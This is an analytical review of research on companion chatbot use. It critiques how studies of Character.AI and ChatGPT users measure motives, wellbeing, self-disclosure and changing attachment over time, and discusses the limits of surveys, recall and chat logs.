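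The positive link did not appear in the analysis based on chat histories, where the preprint's coefficient was −0.08 and not statistically significant. The link may partly reflect how people answer surveys. The difference may also be due to who donated their chat histories, or to sample size, since the smallest effect that a sample of 237 can reliably detect is about twice as large as for a sample of 1,131.

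The researchers then tested whether the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among intensive users. The link was stronger only when they defined companionship by stated motive. A heading in the preprint sums this up as "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being".

The preprint's coefficients don't support that description. Among people with other main uses, wellbeing was 0.29 points higher for each extra unit of intensity. For people who chose companionship, the interaction term of −0.30 cancels this out, leaving a slope of −0.01, so intensive companionship users had about the same wellbeing as light ones. The gap between the groups widened because wellbeing rose with intensity only among people with other main uses.

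The survey measured self-disclosure as willingness to share personal matters with a chatbot. Among people who mainly used chatbots for companionship, those more willing to disclose had lower wellbeing. Among people with other main uses, willingness to disclose had little relationship with wellbeing (a coefficient of 0.07). The preprint's interaction term for companionship is −0.38, which brings the slope for companionship users to −0.31.

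Again, this result was significant only for the stated motive, so it rests on about 133 people. The questions were about whether people feel less shy, less nervous and less embarrassed with a chatbot, and someone who is anxious around other people would tend to agree with all of these. The scale may therefore have measured social anxiety as much as anything that happens in the chats.

The researchers tested whether companionship was more strongly linked to low wellbeing among people who reported having fewer relatives and friends to talk to about private matters. They found no detectable difference on any of the three measures, though people with larger networks had much higher wellbeing.

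In the paper, the positive link between intensity of use and wellbeing was stronger for people with smaller social networks (the interaction between intensity and network size was −0.11). Stanford HAI's announcement instead says that intense use among these people was correlated with poor wellbeing, especially when companionship was their main motive. People with small networks did have lower wellbeing overall, but the data don't show that intense use made it worse.

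### What people disclosed

The researchers also used Llama to find personal disclosures in users' messages and rate how sensitive they were. In the preprint, the most common topic of highly sensitive disclosures was emotional distress (60.8%), followed by desire for romantic connection (41.4%) and current life challenges (31.5%). Suicidal thoughts came up in 18.0% and substance use in 17.5%. Less sensitive disclosures were more often about philosophy or difficulties with learning.

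The preprint presents these as shares of conversations, but, as with the list of topics, they may be shares of people. The researchers told Llama to extract only what users revealed about themselves but didn't tell it how to handle lines users wrote in character, so someone playing a suicidal soldier could have added to the 18.0%.

Even if most of these disclosures were fictional, the rest would matter a great deal. People are unlikely to select "suicidal thoughts" as their primary use of an entertainment app, so a model that relaxed its safeguards for users who said they had come for fun would relax them for some people in danger.

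### Does companionship cause the lower wellbeing?

The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether companionship use or lower wellbeing came first. Selection could account for much of the link. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to choose companionship as their main use and more willing to disclose personal information, and they would probably have reported lower wellbeing even without Character.AI. PsyPost describes a separate study that followed people over time and found initial evidence that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots.

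Network size clearly predicted the stated motive, only weakly predicted the keywords, and didn't predict the proportion of companionship sessions (the coefficient in the preprint was 0.00). People with many friends had the same proportion of companionship sessions as people with few, but were less likely to say they came for companionship. The stated motive has the strongest link with low wellbeing, perhaps partly because it identifies isolated people.

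The preprint's models that include network size are consistent with this. In those models, the gap shrank to 0.22 for the stated motive and 0.14 for the keywords, while the chat coefficient stayed at −0.27. These models also left out intensity, so the differences may not be due to network size alone. If chatbot companionship causes people to lose touch with friends, adjusting for the number of friends would hide some of the harm.

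Each person's motive, keywords and wellbeing scores came from the same ten-minute survey, so their mood that day could also explain the results. Someone having a bad week might have rated their life lower and been more inclined to call a chatbot a companion. The chat histories best address this objection, because mood on the day of the survey can't change what people typed months earlier. The chat coefficient was still negative, which makes it the most valuable of the three despite coming from the smallest sample.

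Some of the written answers may not be the participants' own. When asked how chatbots had improved their life, one person gave an answer that begins "Enhance Productivity: Some users employ chatbots as virtual assistants", which reads like text pasted from a chatbot. If many people answered the keyword question this way, the 51.0% figure would be less trustworthy, though people seem unlikely to use a chatbot to write a few words of description.

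The chat histories are also limited because the users who donated them weren't typical. Donors had to install a browser extension, and they could choose which conversations to share and redact sensitive parts. People were more likely to donate if they were single, were long-standing users, were more willing to disclose or had lower wellbeing. In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, intensive users were less likely to donate according to the table but more likely to according to the accompanying text.

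To correct for this, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to adjust the wellbeing results. But they estimated that chance only from time on the app, gender, age and relationship status. They left out intensity, self-disclosure and wellbeing, although their own analysis had shown all three were related to donating.

This kind of correction also works best when at least one factor affects who donates but doesn't directly affect wellbeing. In the preprint, every factor used to predict donation is also in the wellbeing model, so the correction depends heavily on statistical assumptions. It's hard to tell whether the remaining bias makes the link look stronger or weaker. Mislabelled fiction adds to the uncertainty. Random errors would make the link look weaker than it is, but if unhappy people write sadder stories and the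 model labels those as companionship, the link would look stronger.

The sample also excludes two groups that matter for assessing harm: people under 18, and people who had already stopped using Character.AI, whether because it had hurt them or because they no longer needed it.

All this makes some public statements about the study too strong. In Stanford HAI's announcement, Yang says that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That is a causal claim, and the manuscript acknowledges that the data can't establish cause and effect. In September 2026, several of the same researchers helped write a workshop report with Anthropic staff, *AI Companions* (Linthicum and colleagues, 2026), which treats the net effect of AI companionship as an open question.

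### Asking about harm directly

The survey also included an open question about how chatbots had made people's lives worse, and the answers are more revealing than those to the main-use question. One person had stayed up until 2am role-playing. Another had stopped talking to their husband. A third used to avoid responsibilities to spend time with characters and, when the website went down, would "obsessively refresh the page until it was back up". Many others reported no harm, including one who called it "just a casual hobby".

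These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such problems are, and nobody has tested whether the answers predict how people fare later. They do describe displacement and emotional dependence quite precisely, though, which people can't do by choosing "entertainment" or "companionship" as their reason for using a chatbot. A developer who wants to know who is at risk would probably learn more by asking about lost sleep, neglected relationships and distress during outages than by asking why people use the chatbot. But people can only report problems they have noticed and are willing to admit, and the person refreshing the page every few seconds may not see it as a problem until much later.

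## Why people misreport their reasons and their use

In the Character.AI study *The Rise of AI Companions*, asking for a single main reason missed most of the people who described a companion. A better question can fix that. Other errors are harder to fix because people may not know why they use a chatbot, may forget how often they use it, or may not want to admit it. Making a survey more private helps people who are embarrassed, but not those who have forgotten.

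### Can people tell why they do things?

The best-known evidence that people often can't report their reasons accurately is a study done in a shop. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

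Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this situation offer a cause that seems plausible, rather than observing the cause of their choice and reporting it. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of such answers, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Those things may well have been true, but they don't explain the increase.

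On this account, people get their reasons right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A chatbot's availability at 3am is an obvious reason to talk to it at 3am. The suggestions that usually end its replies are easier to overlook. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Someone who stayed an extra half-hour by following suggestions would probably say the topic was interesting, but this is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask people why they carried on.

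The stocking experiment is also a fairly odd test, because the four pairs were identical and any reason to do with quality had to be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects that the experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer much, because a developer who asks why people use a chatbot wants to know the causes.

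*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers estimated the same weights from their choices. Within each person, the correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the participant did. So people seem to know something about their own decisions that they couldn't have learned just by observing their choices.

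But these participants could see all nine attributes and were reporting on choices they had just made. A motive questionnaire resembles this task when it lists attractions that users have noticed, such as fun, advice or company, but it can't measure an influence that nobody thought to list. Petra is probably right that she enjoys the stories her ship's captain tells, but she is a worse judge of whether she would have gone to bed earlier if the captain hadn't ended every message with a question.

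A fluent explanation is also weak evidence that a stated reason is accurate. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which people choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then hands them the other one as if they had picked it. Many then explain why they prefer the face they didn't choose.

### What people forget

People asked about their main use of a chatbot have to sum up months of conversations, so their answers depend on memory as well as self-knowledge. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons of people's self-reported digital media use with the use logged by their devices or accounts. The comparisons covered about 52,000 participants and mostly concerned phones and social media. The correlation was 0.38, so people's estimates accounted for only about 14% of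 the variation in logged use.

Researchers can't simply adjust for misreported use, because the errors go both ways. In 49 comparisons of average use, the self-reported figure was too high in 23, too low in 23 and within 5% of the logged figure in three.

Parry and colleagues found an even lower correlation, 0.25, between logged use and scores on questionnaires about *problematic* use. Heavy use can be deliberate, so scores on a questionnaire about losing control shouldn't simply track hours, and the low correlation isn't necessarily due to poor memory.

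People seem to report their use more accurately when asked about a recent period. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared phone tracking with the estimates of 495 adolescents. Tracked social media use averaged 1.64 hours. The adolescents' estimates just after the tracking averaged 1.63 hours, but their estimates for the past year averaged 1.44 hours. Averages can match even when individual estimates are far off, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

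People's errors may also be related to their wellbeing. In the same study, past-year estimates had a small correlation with symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, but tracked use did not. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites earlier research in which people whose estimates differed more from their logs were more depressed and lonelier. A survey could therefore find a link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness partly because lonely people remember their use differently.

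People can also mistake their current attitudes for the ones they used to hold. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, and many changed their minds. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, those students gave their new opinion. Long-standing users who are asked why they first downloaded a companion app might similarly give the reasons they have now.

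### What people won't admit

Students seem reluctant to admit using AI. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* describes a survey by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas in which about 60% of students said they used AI, compared with 90% when asked about their peers. The survey had 338 respondents, according to The Hechinger Report. In a second survey, of 98 undergraduates, students said that admitting AI use was like admitting they were lazy or unable to do the work.

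The 30-point gap is weaker evidence of lying than it looks. As The Hechinger Report describes the question, 90% believed "the average student" used AI. If 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it, and everyone could truthfully say so. The researchers also accept that students may overestimate their peers' use. Answers about frequency are stronger evidence. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says students typically estimated that others used AI four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one.

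A list experiment can test for this kind of concealment more directly. Researchers show some people a list of harmless statements and others the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many are true of them. The difference between the two averages gives the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true, without revealing who they are. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and found almost three times as much AI cheating as when they asked students directly.

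Concealment isn't always the explanation, though. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied how often Prolific participants use AI to help with the research they are paid for. They surveyed 2,500 participants and matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records.

| How the researchers measured it | Who | Ever used AI to help with a study |
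|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 people from the survey | 11.3% |
| List experiment | 1,996 people from the survey | 14.2% |
| ChatGPT histories | 408 weekly ChatGPT users | 68.4% |

The fact that the histories came from different people can't easily explain the gap. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. If these weekly users resembled the people who donated their histories, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, nearly four times the share who said they had.

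If shame or fear of losing pay were the main reason for underreporting, the list experiment's estimate should have been much closer to the rate in the histories. It was not detectably higher than the estimate from the direct question, and even the top of its margin of error was only 19%. Forgetting seems more likely, because most people had few assisted submissions to remember. Of the 408 people, 21 produced 64% of the assisted submissions. The other 387 averaged fewer than seven each, in a group that averaged about 1,700 submissions per person. Some people may also have had a narrower idea than the researchers of what counts as help, and the model that classified the chats will have made some mistakes.

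Someone who confided in ChatGPT on two bad nights last year could easily forget it, even though the reply may have mattered most on those nights. AI help appeared in only 1% of all submissions, so pasted chatbot text is less likely to have badly distorted the surveys that recruited companion users through Prolific.

Some people are ashamed of their AI companions. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults' relationships with AI, said "I hate living a lie". People interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) hid such relationships from friends and family so that nobody would call them delusional. Manoli and colleagues also found shame among heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. But all these people told researchers about their AI use, so people who keep a companion secret at home may still report it in an anonymous survey.

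Stigma may change which reason people give. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), who described having healthy relationships, often met the assumption that people with AI companions can't get along with others. Someone tired of that assumption might well choose "curiosity" over "loneliness" on a survey that lists both. The paper's interviews don't show how often this happens, but a list experiment about loneliness as a motive would be a good way to find out.

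### Checking answers against the same people's chats

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether people who call ChatGPT a friend talk to it differently. They showed a short pop-up survey to two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. One group was a random sample, and the other was "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In all, 4,076 people responded.

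The researchers then ran 25 automated classifiers on transcripts of the users' voice conversations. Each classifier prompted a model to look for one sign of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. About 400 people had completed the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English, so the researchers could compare their answers with their chats.

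People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection, sought support, and showed signs of loneliness, vulnerability and possible dependence in a larger share of their conversations. This is good evidence that what people say about the relationship is related to how they use the chatbot.

The comparison only partly supports the premise that people report their reasons accurately, because the survey mostly asked how users saw ChatGPT, not why they used it. Someone who starts using it for help with spelling can come to see it as a friend. The comparison also relies on averages, so it doesn't show how many of the people who denied that ChatGPT was a friend still had emotional conversations with it.

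Power users' chats showed more emotional cues than the random sample's on every classifier, and more than twice as many on some, but the two groups gave broadly similar survey answers. The random sample reported relying on ChatGPT for casual conversation slightly more than power users did. This doesn't contradict the chat data, since casual conversation needn't be emotional. The respondents may also have been unusual, because the survey pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

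Someone who says they use a chatbot for company has noticed that reason, remembered it and been willing to admit it. Someone who doesn't say so may have no such reason, or may have overlooked it, forgotten it or chosen not to admit it. That may be part of why, in the Character.AI study, choosing companionship revealed more about a user than choosing another reason.

### What a chat log can't show

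Logs don't depend on memory or honesty in the same way, but they record words, not purposes. The paper by Phang and colleagues also reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers gave some of them personal topics to discuss, such as their most treasured memory, and these people's conversations triggered the emotional classifiers more often. They raised those topics because the researchers had told them to, in a study that paid $100, but nobody could have learned that from the classifier results alone.

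The trial also gave some participants a voice with a more engaging personality and others a more distant, professional one. The assistant used more emotional cues with the engaging voice, but users did not clearly do the same. Any measure that counts emotional cues from both sides of a conversation will therefore partly reflect the product's personality.

Role-play is even harder to interpret. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) sorted the motives that Character.AI users described and found several that could lead to the same kind of scene. Some people wanted to enter a fictional world they loved, and others wanted to get emotional support or play out family relationships they didn't have in real life. Petra and her captain could declare their love in the same words whether she is writing fiction, rehearsing what she wants to tell a colleague, or falling for the captain.

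A classifier's label can also suggest more than the classifier detects. Karnam and colleagues found that 22.5% of users' messages seemed to treat ChatGPT as human. But 71.7% of those messages qualified at least partly because they addressed it as "you", and others qualified because they said "please". A request such as "Can you please fix this formula?" would count on both grounds.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations using Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The researcher sees only the categories and their percentages. Anthropic found that bad wording can lead to misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

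Anthropic's staff deal with this by refining their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results needed a privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. A classifier that recognises love stories in one collection may therefore need retesting before anyone uses it on another.

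Logs are incomplete, too. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% of the people who donated ChatGPT histories also used another AI service more than once a month. Someone might use ChatGPT for coursework and confide in Replika, in which case their ChatGPT history would show only the coursework.

Emotional dependence is especially hard to see in a log, because it includes distress when the chatbot is unavailable. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their chats, but the researchers saw no similar pattern for people who scored higher on emotional dependence early on.

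A researcher could learn from Petra's log that she talked to the captain until 1am on eleven nights in March, and that on most of those nights the captain proposed one more scene. Petra has probably forgotten both. But only she can say whether she meant the declaration of love, who she might have phoned instead, and how she felt after closing the app.

### Better ways to ask

The simplest improvement is to let people rate each motive separately, as *Living with AI Companions*, the follow-up to the Character.AI study, did. It also asked an open question about the relationship, which allowed for answers the researchers hadn't thought of. Those answers had to be sorted, though, and two annotators checked the sorting on only 30 of them.

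People can also consult their own records. Respondents to the questionnaire in *Safety Nudges* (2026) are asked to look over their past month's chat history before estimating how many messages they sent per day and how important the conversations were. This takes almost no effort and would remind them of occasional bad nights as well as their habits. A companion app could likewise show users last month's conversations before asking what they had wanted from them.

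Diaries rely even less on memory. In *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support kept a diary for two weeks, writing an entry within a few hours of each such conversation. They explained why they had turned to the AI and how the conversation had felt, and could attach the transcript. The researchers then interviewed them. The diaries produced 92 entries and 75 transcripts, so for many conversations the study has both the transcript and the user's reasons, recorded soon afterwards.

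The method is demanding, and it selects people who are comfortable discussing their habit. Of the 178 who expressed interest, 61 were eligible, 32 agreed to take part and 24 finished. The study excluded anyone taking mental-health medication. Participants also wrote entries only about conversations they already regarded as emotional support, so Petra, who thinks of the captain as entertainment, might never have written one. Asking for entries after a random selection of all chats would fix this last problem.

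List experiments are better suited to embarrassing motives, but they need large samples. Sehgal and colleagues' experiment had almost 2,000 participants, but its margin of error still ran from about 10% to 19%. List experiments also measure only how common a motive is in a group, so they could help a developer choose default behaviour but not decide how to treat Petra.

People can't report an influence they haven't noticed, however a questionnaire is worded. Nisbett and Wilson detected the effect of a stocking's position only because they counted which stockings people chose. To find out whether closing suggestions keep people talking, a company could remove them for a random half of users and compare how long the two groups stay. Phang and colleagues argue that users should have to opt in to experiments on emotional wellbeing. That is reasonable, but the people who agree may not be the ones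 who find it hardest to stop.

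## How reasons for use change after people start

Someone can accurately say why they downloaded a chatbot and be using it for a different reason six months later. If this happens often, many answers given at sign-up will go out of date, however well the developer words the question.

### People who weren't looking for a companion

Many people with AI partners say they did not set out to find one. *My Boyfriend is AI*, an analysis of the subreddit r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, found that 10.2% of posts described a relationship that began unintentionally, compared with 6.5% that described a deliberate choice. Most of the unintentional relationships (6.6% of posts) began with practical tasks, and the rest mainly with entertainment or curiosity. One member wrote, "I only made a ChatGPT account to see what all the fuss was about."

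These are shares of 1,506 top-ranked posts, not of users. Only 16.7% of the posts, about 250, said how the relationship began. Of those, about 61% described an unintentional start and 39% a deliberate one, so the paper's statement that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" is too strong even for this forum. The researchers used a model to label the posts and repeated the labelling with a second model, but agreement between the two sets of labels was only moderate.

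The forum may also overrepresent stories of accidental love. Reddit gave the researchers only the most popular posts, and a romance that grows out of a work project makes a better story than one with an app bought for the purpose. Members introducing their partners often stress that the relationship developed slowly and that they aren't lonely. They may well be right, but people who expect ridicule have a reason to say these things. People who set out to find a partner may also post elsewhere, since only 1.6% of posts mentioned Replika, a companion app, while 36.7% mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI.

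The forum's main limitation for a developer is that it attracts people whose chatbot use has already become a relationship. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for work and five fall in love with it, while 20 people install a romance app and four fall in love. Unintentional relationships would outnumber deliberate ones, even though the romance app's users were 40 times as likely to fall in love. The posts show that practical use sometimes leads to romance, but not how often.

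Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, suggest how asking for practical help might lead to companionship. Someone asks for help with a tense email and mentions being angry with a colleague. The chatbot responds sympathetically, which encourages them to say more. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship that grows out of working together. The account is plausible, but their evidence that companionship often starts this way comes largely from the same Reddit study. They separately argue, based on a month-long trial, that good experiences of AI support make people want more of it.

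Interviews give clearer examples of how reasons change. A participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) created a character to help with a new healthcare job, talked to her daily and moved on to other subjects. "At one point, I started calling her a friend," the participant said. Another began with requests such as a cookie recipe and later used several chatbots for emotional support. For some people, attachment faded. One now only checks in occasionally on what they call "a little zoo that lives in my computer". Others expected to stop once a difficult period had passed.

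### The same users a year later

The best evidence on how use changes comes from *Living with AI Companions*, the September 2026 follow-up to the Character.AI study. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users, and 439 of them answered a second survey about 12 months later. By then 108 had stopped using chatbots and 331 were still using them.

Among those 331 people, the number who described their chatbots in companionship terms rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). The researchers used the same question wording and the same classification model both times. A net increase of 44 would be unlikely by chance, even if as many people as possible had switched in both directions.

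The paper doesn't report how many individuals changed their answer, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Among continuing users, the coefficient linking the first description to the second was 0.37. Treating this as a simple correlation gives the following:

| | Described a companion a year later | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described a companion at first | About 143 | About 30 | 173 |
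| Did not | About 74 | About 84 | 158 |
| Total | 217 | 114 | 331 |

By this estimate, nearly a third of continuing users changed their answer, and almost half of those who hadn't described a companion at first described one a year later. Some of these changes will be noise, because people may choose different keywords on different days and the model makes mistakes.

The companionship label was also broad. The model's instructions gave "helper, adviser, mentor" as an example that should count, so some of the 217 may have seen their chatbot as a good teacher. When the researchers sorted the descriptions into narrower categories, the results changed much less. Supportive companions rose from 40.2% to 42.3% and romantic partners from 3.3% to 3.6%, while tools, assistants and systems fell from 43.8% to 40.5%.

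The narrower percentages add up to nearly 100%, which suggests that each person or description received a single label. If so, many of the new companionship users probably added companionship to their existing uses. The number of people who described more than one type of use rose from 153 to 180, which fits this explanation.

Character.AI may have changed as well as its users. The researchers had no access to its updates, so they couldn't tell whether the characters had become more companionable. People may also have become more used to calling a chatbot a companion, even if they treated it the same way.

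The first survey didn't record people's reasons at sign-up either, because it covered only established users. The study therefore missed the first few weeks, when reasons might change fastest. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 existing companion users a new, generic chatbot. Within three weeks, the users saw it in much the same way as their own companions.

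### Does heavy use lead to companionship?

In *Living with AI Companions*, people who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey reported more companionship and self-disclosure at the second, a year later (coefficients of 0.32 and 0.28). Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity would score about 0.32 standard deviations higher on companionship at the second survey than someone of average intensity with the same initial main use and willingness to disclose.

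Part of this result reflects who stopped using chatbots, because the researchers gave the 108 people who had quit a score of zero for companionship and disclosure, and lighter users were more likely to have quit. Among people still using chatbots, the coefficients were 0.28 for companionship and 0.19 for disclosure.

The 0.32 may also include existing companionship. The researchers adjusted for this using people's initial answers to a question about their main use, but in the first study that question missed about four-fifths of the people who described a companion. The intensity scale also partly measures companionship, so some people probably scored high on it because they already had a companion.

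A second analysis used people's own descriptions from both surveys, which is a better test of whether companionship is new. The coefficient was 0.20 for the whole group and a statistically insignificant 0.10 for continuing users. Heavy use may deepen existing companionship, but the evidence that it creates companionship is much weaker.

People who had chosen companionship as their main use gave higher companionship ratings a year later (a coefficient of 0.49) and used chatbots more intensively (0.40). But they were no more or less likely than others to have stopped using them.

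### Two possible routes to lower wellbeing

The researchers then tested two ways chatbot use might lower wellbeing. One is sustained use, in which people who start out using chatbots heavily continue to do so, and this later use lowers their wellbeing. The other is displacement, in which heavier users spend less time with others in person, and that lowers their wellbeing.

The indirect effect of early intensity on wellbeing through sustained use is about −0.03. This is the product of the coefficient from early to later intensity (0.42) and the coefficient from later intensity to wellbeing (−0.08, after adjusting for wellbeing at the first survey). Someone one standard deviation higher in early intensity would be expected to have wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route, or roughly 0.04 points on the seven-point scale.

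The table gives the results for all 439 people. The last column starts from use at the second survey because the researchers didn't measure time with people at the first.

| Measure of use | Early use, direct link to later wellbeing | Early use, through sustained use | Later use, through less time with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from descriptions | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
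| Companionship, from stated uses | −0.03 | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

None of the direct links was statistically significant. They are at least as large as the indirect ones but less precise, so the study doesn't rule out a small direct effect. The sustained-use result for stated uses (−0.01) wasn't significant either, and the other three results were only narrowly significant. Wellbeing at the first survey predicted wellbeing a year later far better than anything about people's chatbot use did, with a coefficient of about 0.75.

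In *Living with AI Companions*, lower in-person interaction accounted for less than a third of the link between intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing (about −0.02, with −0.06 remaining). The proportions for companionship and disclosure are similar, so the claim in the abstract that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link is too strong. The remaining −0.06 wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't mean time with people explained it. Among continuing users, the remaining link was −0.11 and was significant.

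The timing is a bigger problem, because later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing all came from the second survey, and the question about time with people covered only the previous week. Someone who was depressed that month might have seen fewer friends and talked to chatbots more as a result. Others might have seen few people all along. The study can't distinguish these cases from chatbot use displacing time with people.

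The researchers tried to address this by simulating chatbot use between the two surveys, using weighted averages of each person's two scores. The link with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This could mean that recent use matters most or that unhappy people were using chatbots more at the time of the second survey, and averages of the same two scores can't show which.

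Dropout adds more uncertainty, since 63% of the original participants didn't return. Nearly all of them had left Prolific, probably for reasons unrelated to chatbots, which is somewhat reassuring. But heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. Average wellbeing was about 0.4 points lower in the second survey than in the first, and much of that difference could be due to who answered.

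The correction for dropout was better than the one for chat donation in the first study. It accounted for intensity, wellbeing, self-disclosure and the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who returned but has no obvious effect on wellbeing. It still can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure.

### Practical motives and attachment

Sahandi and Banks found that the most attached users were also the most practically motivated. They asked how far qualities such as "effective" and "productive" motivated people to interact with their AI companion. The average rose from 4.56 out of 7 in the least attached of five groups to 6.95 in the most attached. Between the same two groups, the sense of being in tune with the AI rose from 1.57 to 6.69. This suggests that companionship doesn't usually replace practical use, so a developer who waits for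 users to stop describing the chatbot as useful might not notice that they have become attached.

Practical motivation didn't always rise with feeling in tune with the AI. Two middle groups had nearly the same practical motivation (5.21 and 5.40), but the first scored 4.28 for being in tune with the AI and the second only 2.87. Enthusiasm could also explain some of the pattern, because people who love a product may rate everything good about it highly. Still, practical motivation was above the midpoint in every group, so we can't infer much about whether someone is attached to a chatbot from their saying it is useful.

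The role people gave the AI was more informative. In the least attached group, 28% called it an assistant or collaborator and 28% gave it an intimate role, such as friend, partner or sibling. In the most attached group, under 1% called it an assistant and 65% gave it an intimate role.

The 467 people each answered only one survey, so the groups aren't stages that a user passes through. Someone in the most attached group may have been attached from the first week. But the results show why growing attachment could be hard to spot from stated motives, because the practical reason can remain true and even become stronger.

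### How AI romances began and changed

*The AI Amplifier Effect* is based on interviews with 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with AI, recruited mainly from the Chinese platform rednote. Fashion strongly influenced how these relationships started. When describing how theirs began, 21 of the 30 mentioned the same influencer, who had posted about dating a ChatGPT persona, and five said friends had recommended a platform. Others had turned to AI after a break-up, a rejection or a period of poor health.

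Curiosity and emotional need may overlap. Being left by a partner might lead someone to try a companion chatbot they had seen an influencer using, and that person could truthfully choose "curiosity" in a survey.

Twelve people described their relationship with AI as virtual, eight said it had changed from virtual to real, six said it was both, and four called it real. The eight who described a change had typically been involved with AI for well over a year, compared with about four months for those who called the relationship virtual. We would expect this difference if attachment grows with time, but also if people who don't become attached tend to stop using it.

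Some people changed how they treated the AI. One had begun as a "director" who rewrote any reply that didn't suit the story. Another had written strict instructions for her AI partner, then deleted them because prompting him came to feel like bullying. Neither change would appear in a record of why they first signed up.

Similar reasons for starting also led to different outcomes, as with two women who both wanted emotional relief. One modelled her AI on a violent former boyfriend because she missed him, then gradually reshaped it into a supportive guide. She said she had become calmer at work and more confident. The other, who was unemployed because of health problems, began using AI to vent her feelings. Although her therapist at first encouraged this, she later became more self-centred and less patient with her friends, and the therapist advised her not to rely on it so much.

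The interviewers argue that AI amplifies whatever emotional state or habits a person brings to it. This fits people who became more withdrawn, but the woman who missed her violent boyfriend improved even though she had been depressed and suicidal. The interviewers say the AI amplified her hidden strengths. If AI can amplify either a person's problems or their hidden strengths, the theory can explain any outcome afterward, but developers can't use it to predict which one to expect.

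At least eight of the people interviewed said that relying on AI had made them less interested in seeing friends and family. Most participants were young women. The interviews can't show how common this loss of interest is, because participants had to be in a current relationship with an AI and to have posted or commented about it at least ten times. These criteria would have excluded people who tried an AI relationship for a week and then returned to using the app for other purposes, such as homework.

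### What a sign-up answer can tell a developer later

People who give companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot are more likely than others to be using one for companionship a year later, so the answer is useful, but it doesn't predict later use precisely. In *Living with AI Companions*, the initial choice alone accounted for only about 5% of the variation in companionship ratings a year later, or about 10% among continuing users. Participants first chose a single reason and later gave separate ratings, which may have weakened the link.

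Suh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between motivation scores a year apart. Those scores measured how keen people were, and someone can stay just as keen on a chatbot while using it for new things, so the correlation doesn't show that people's reasons stayed the same.

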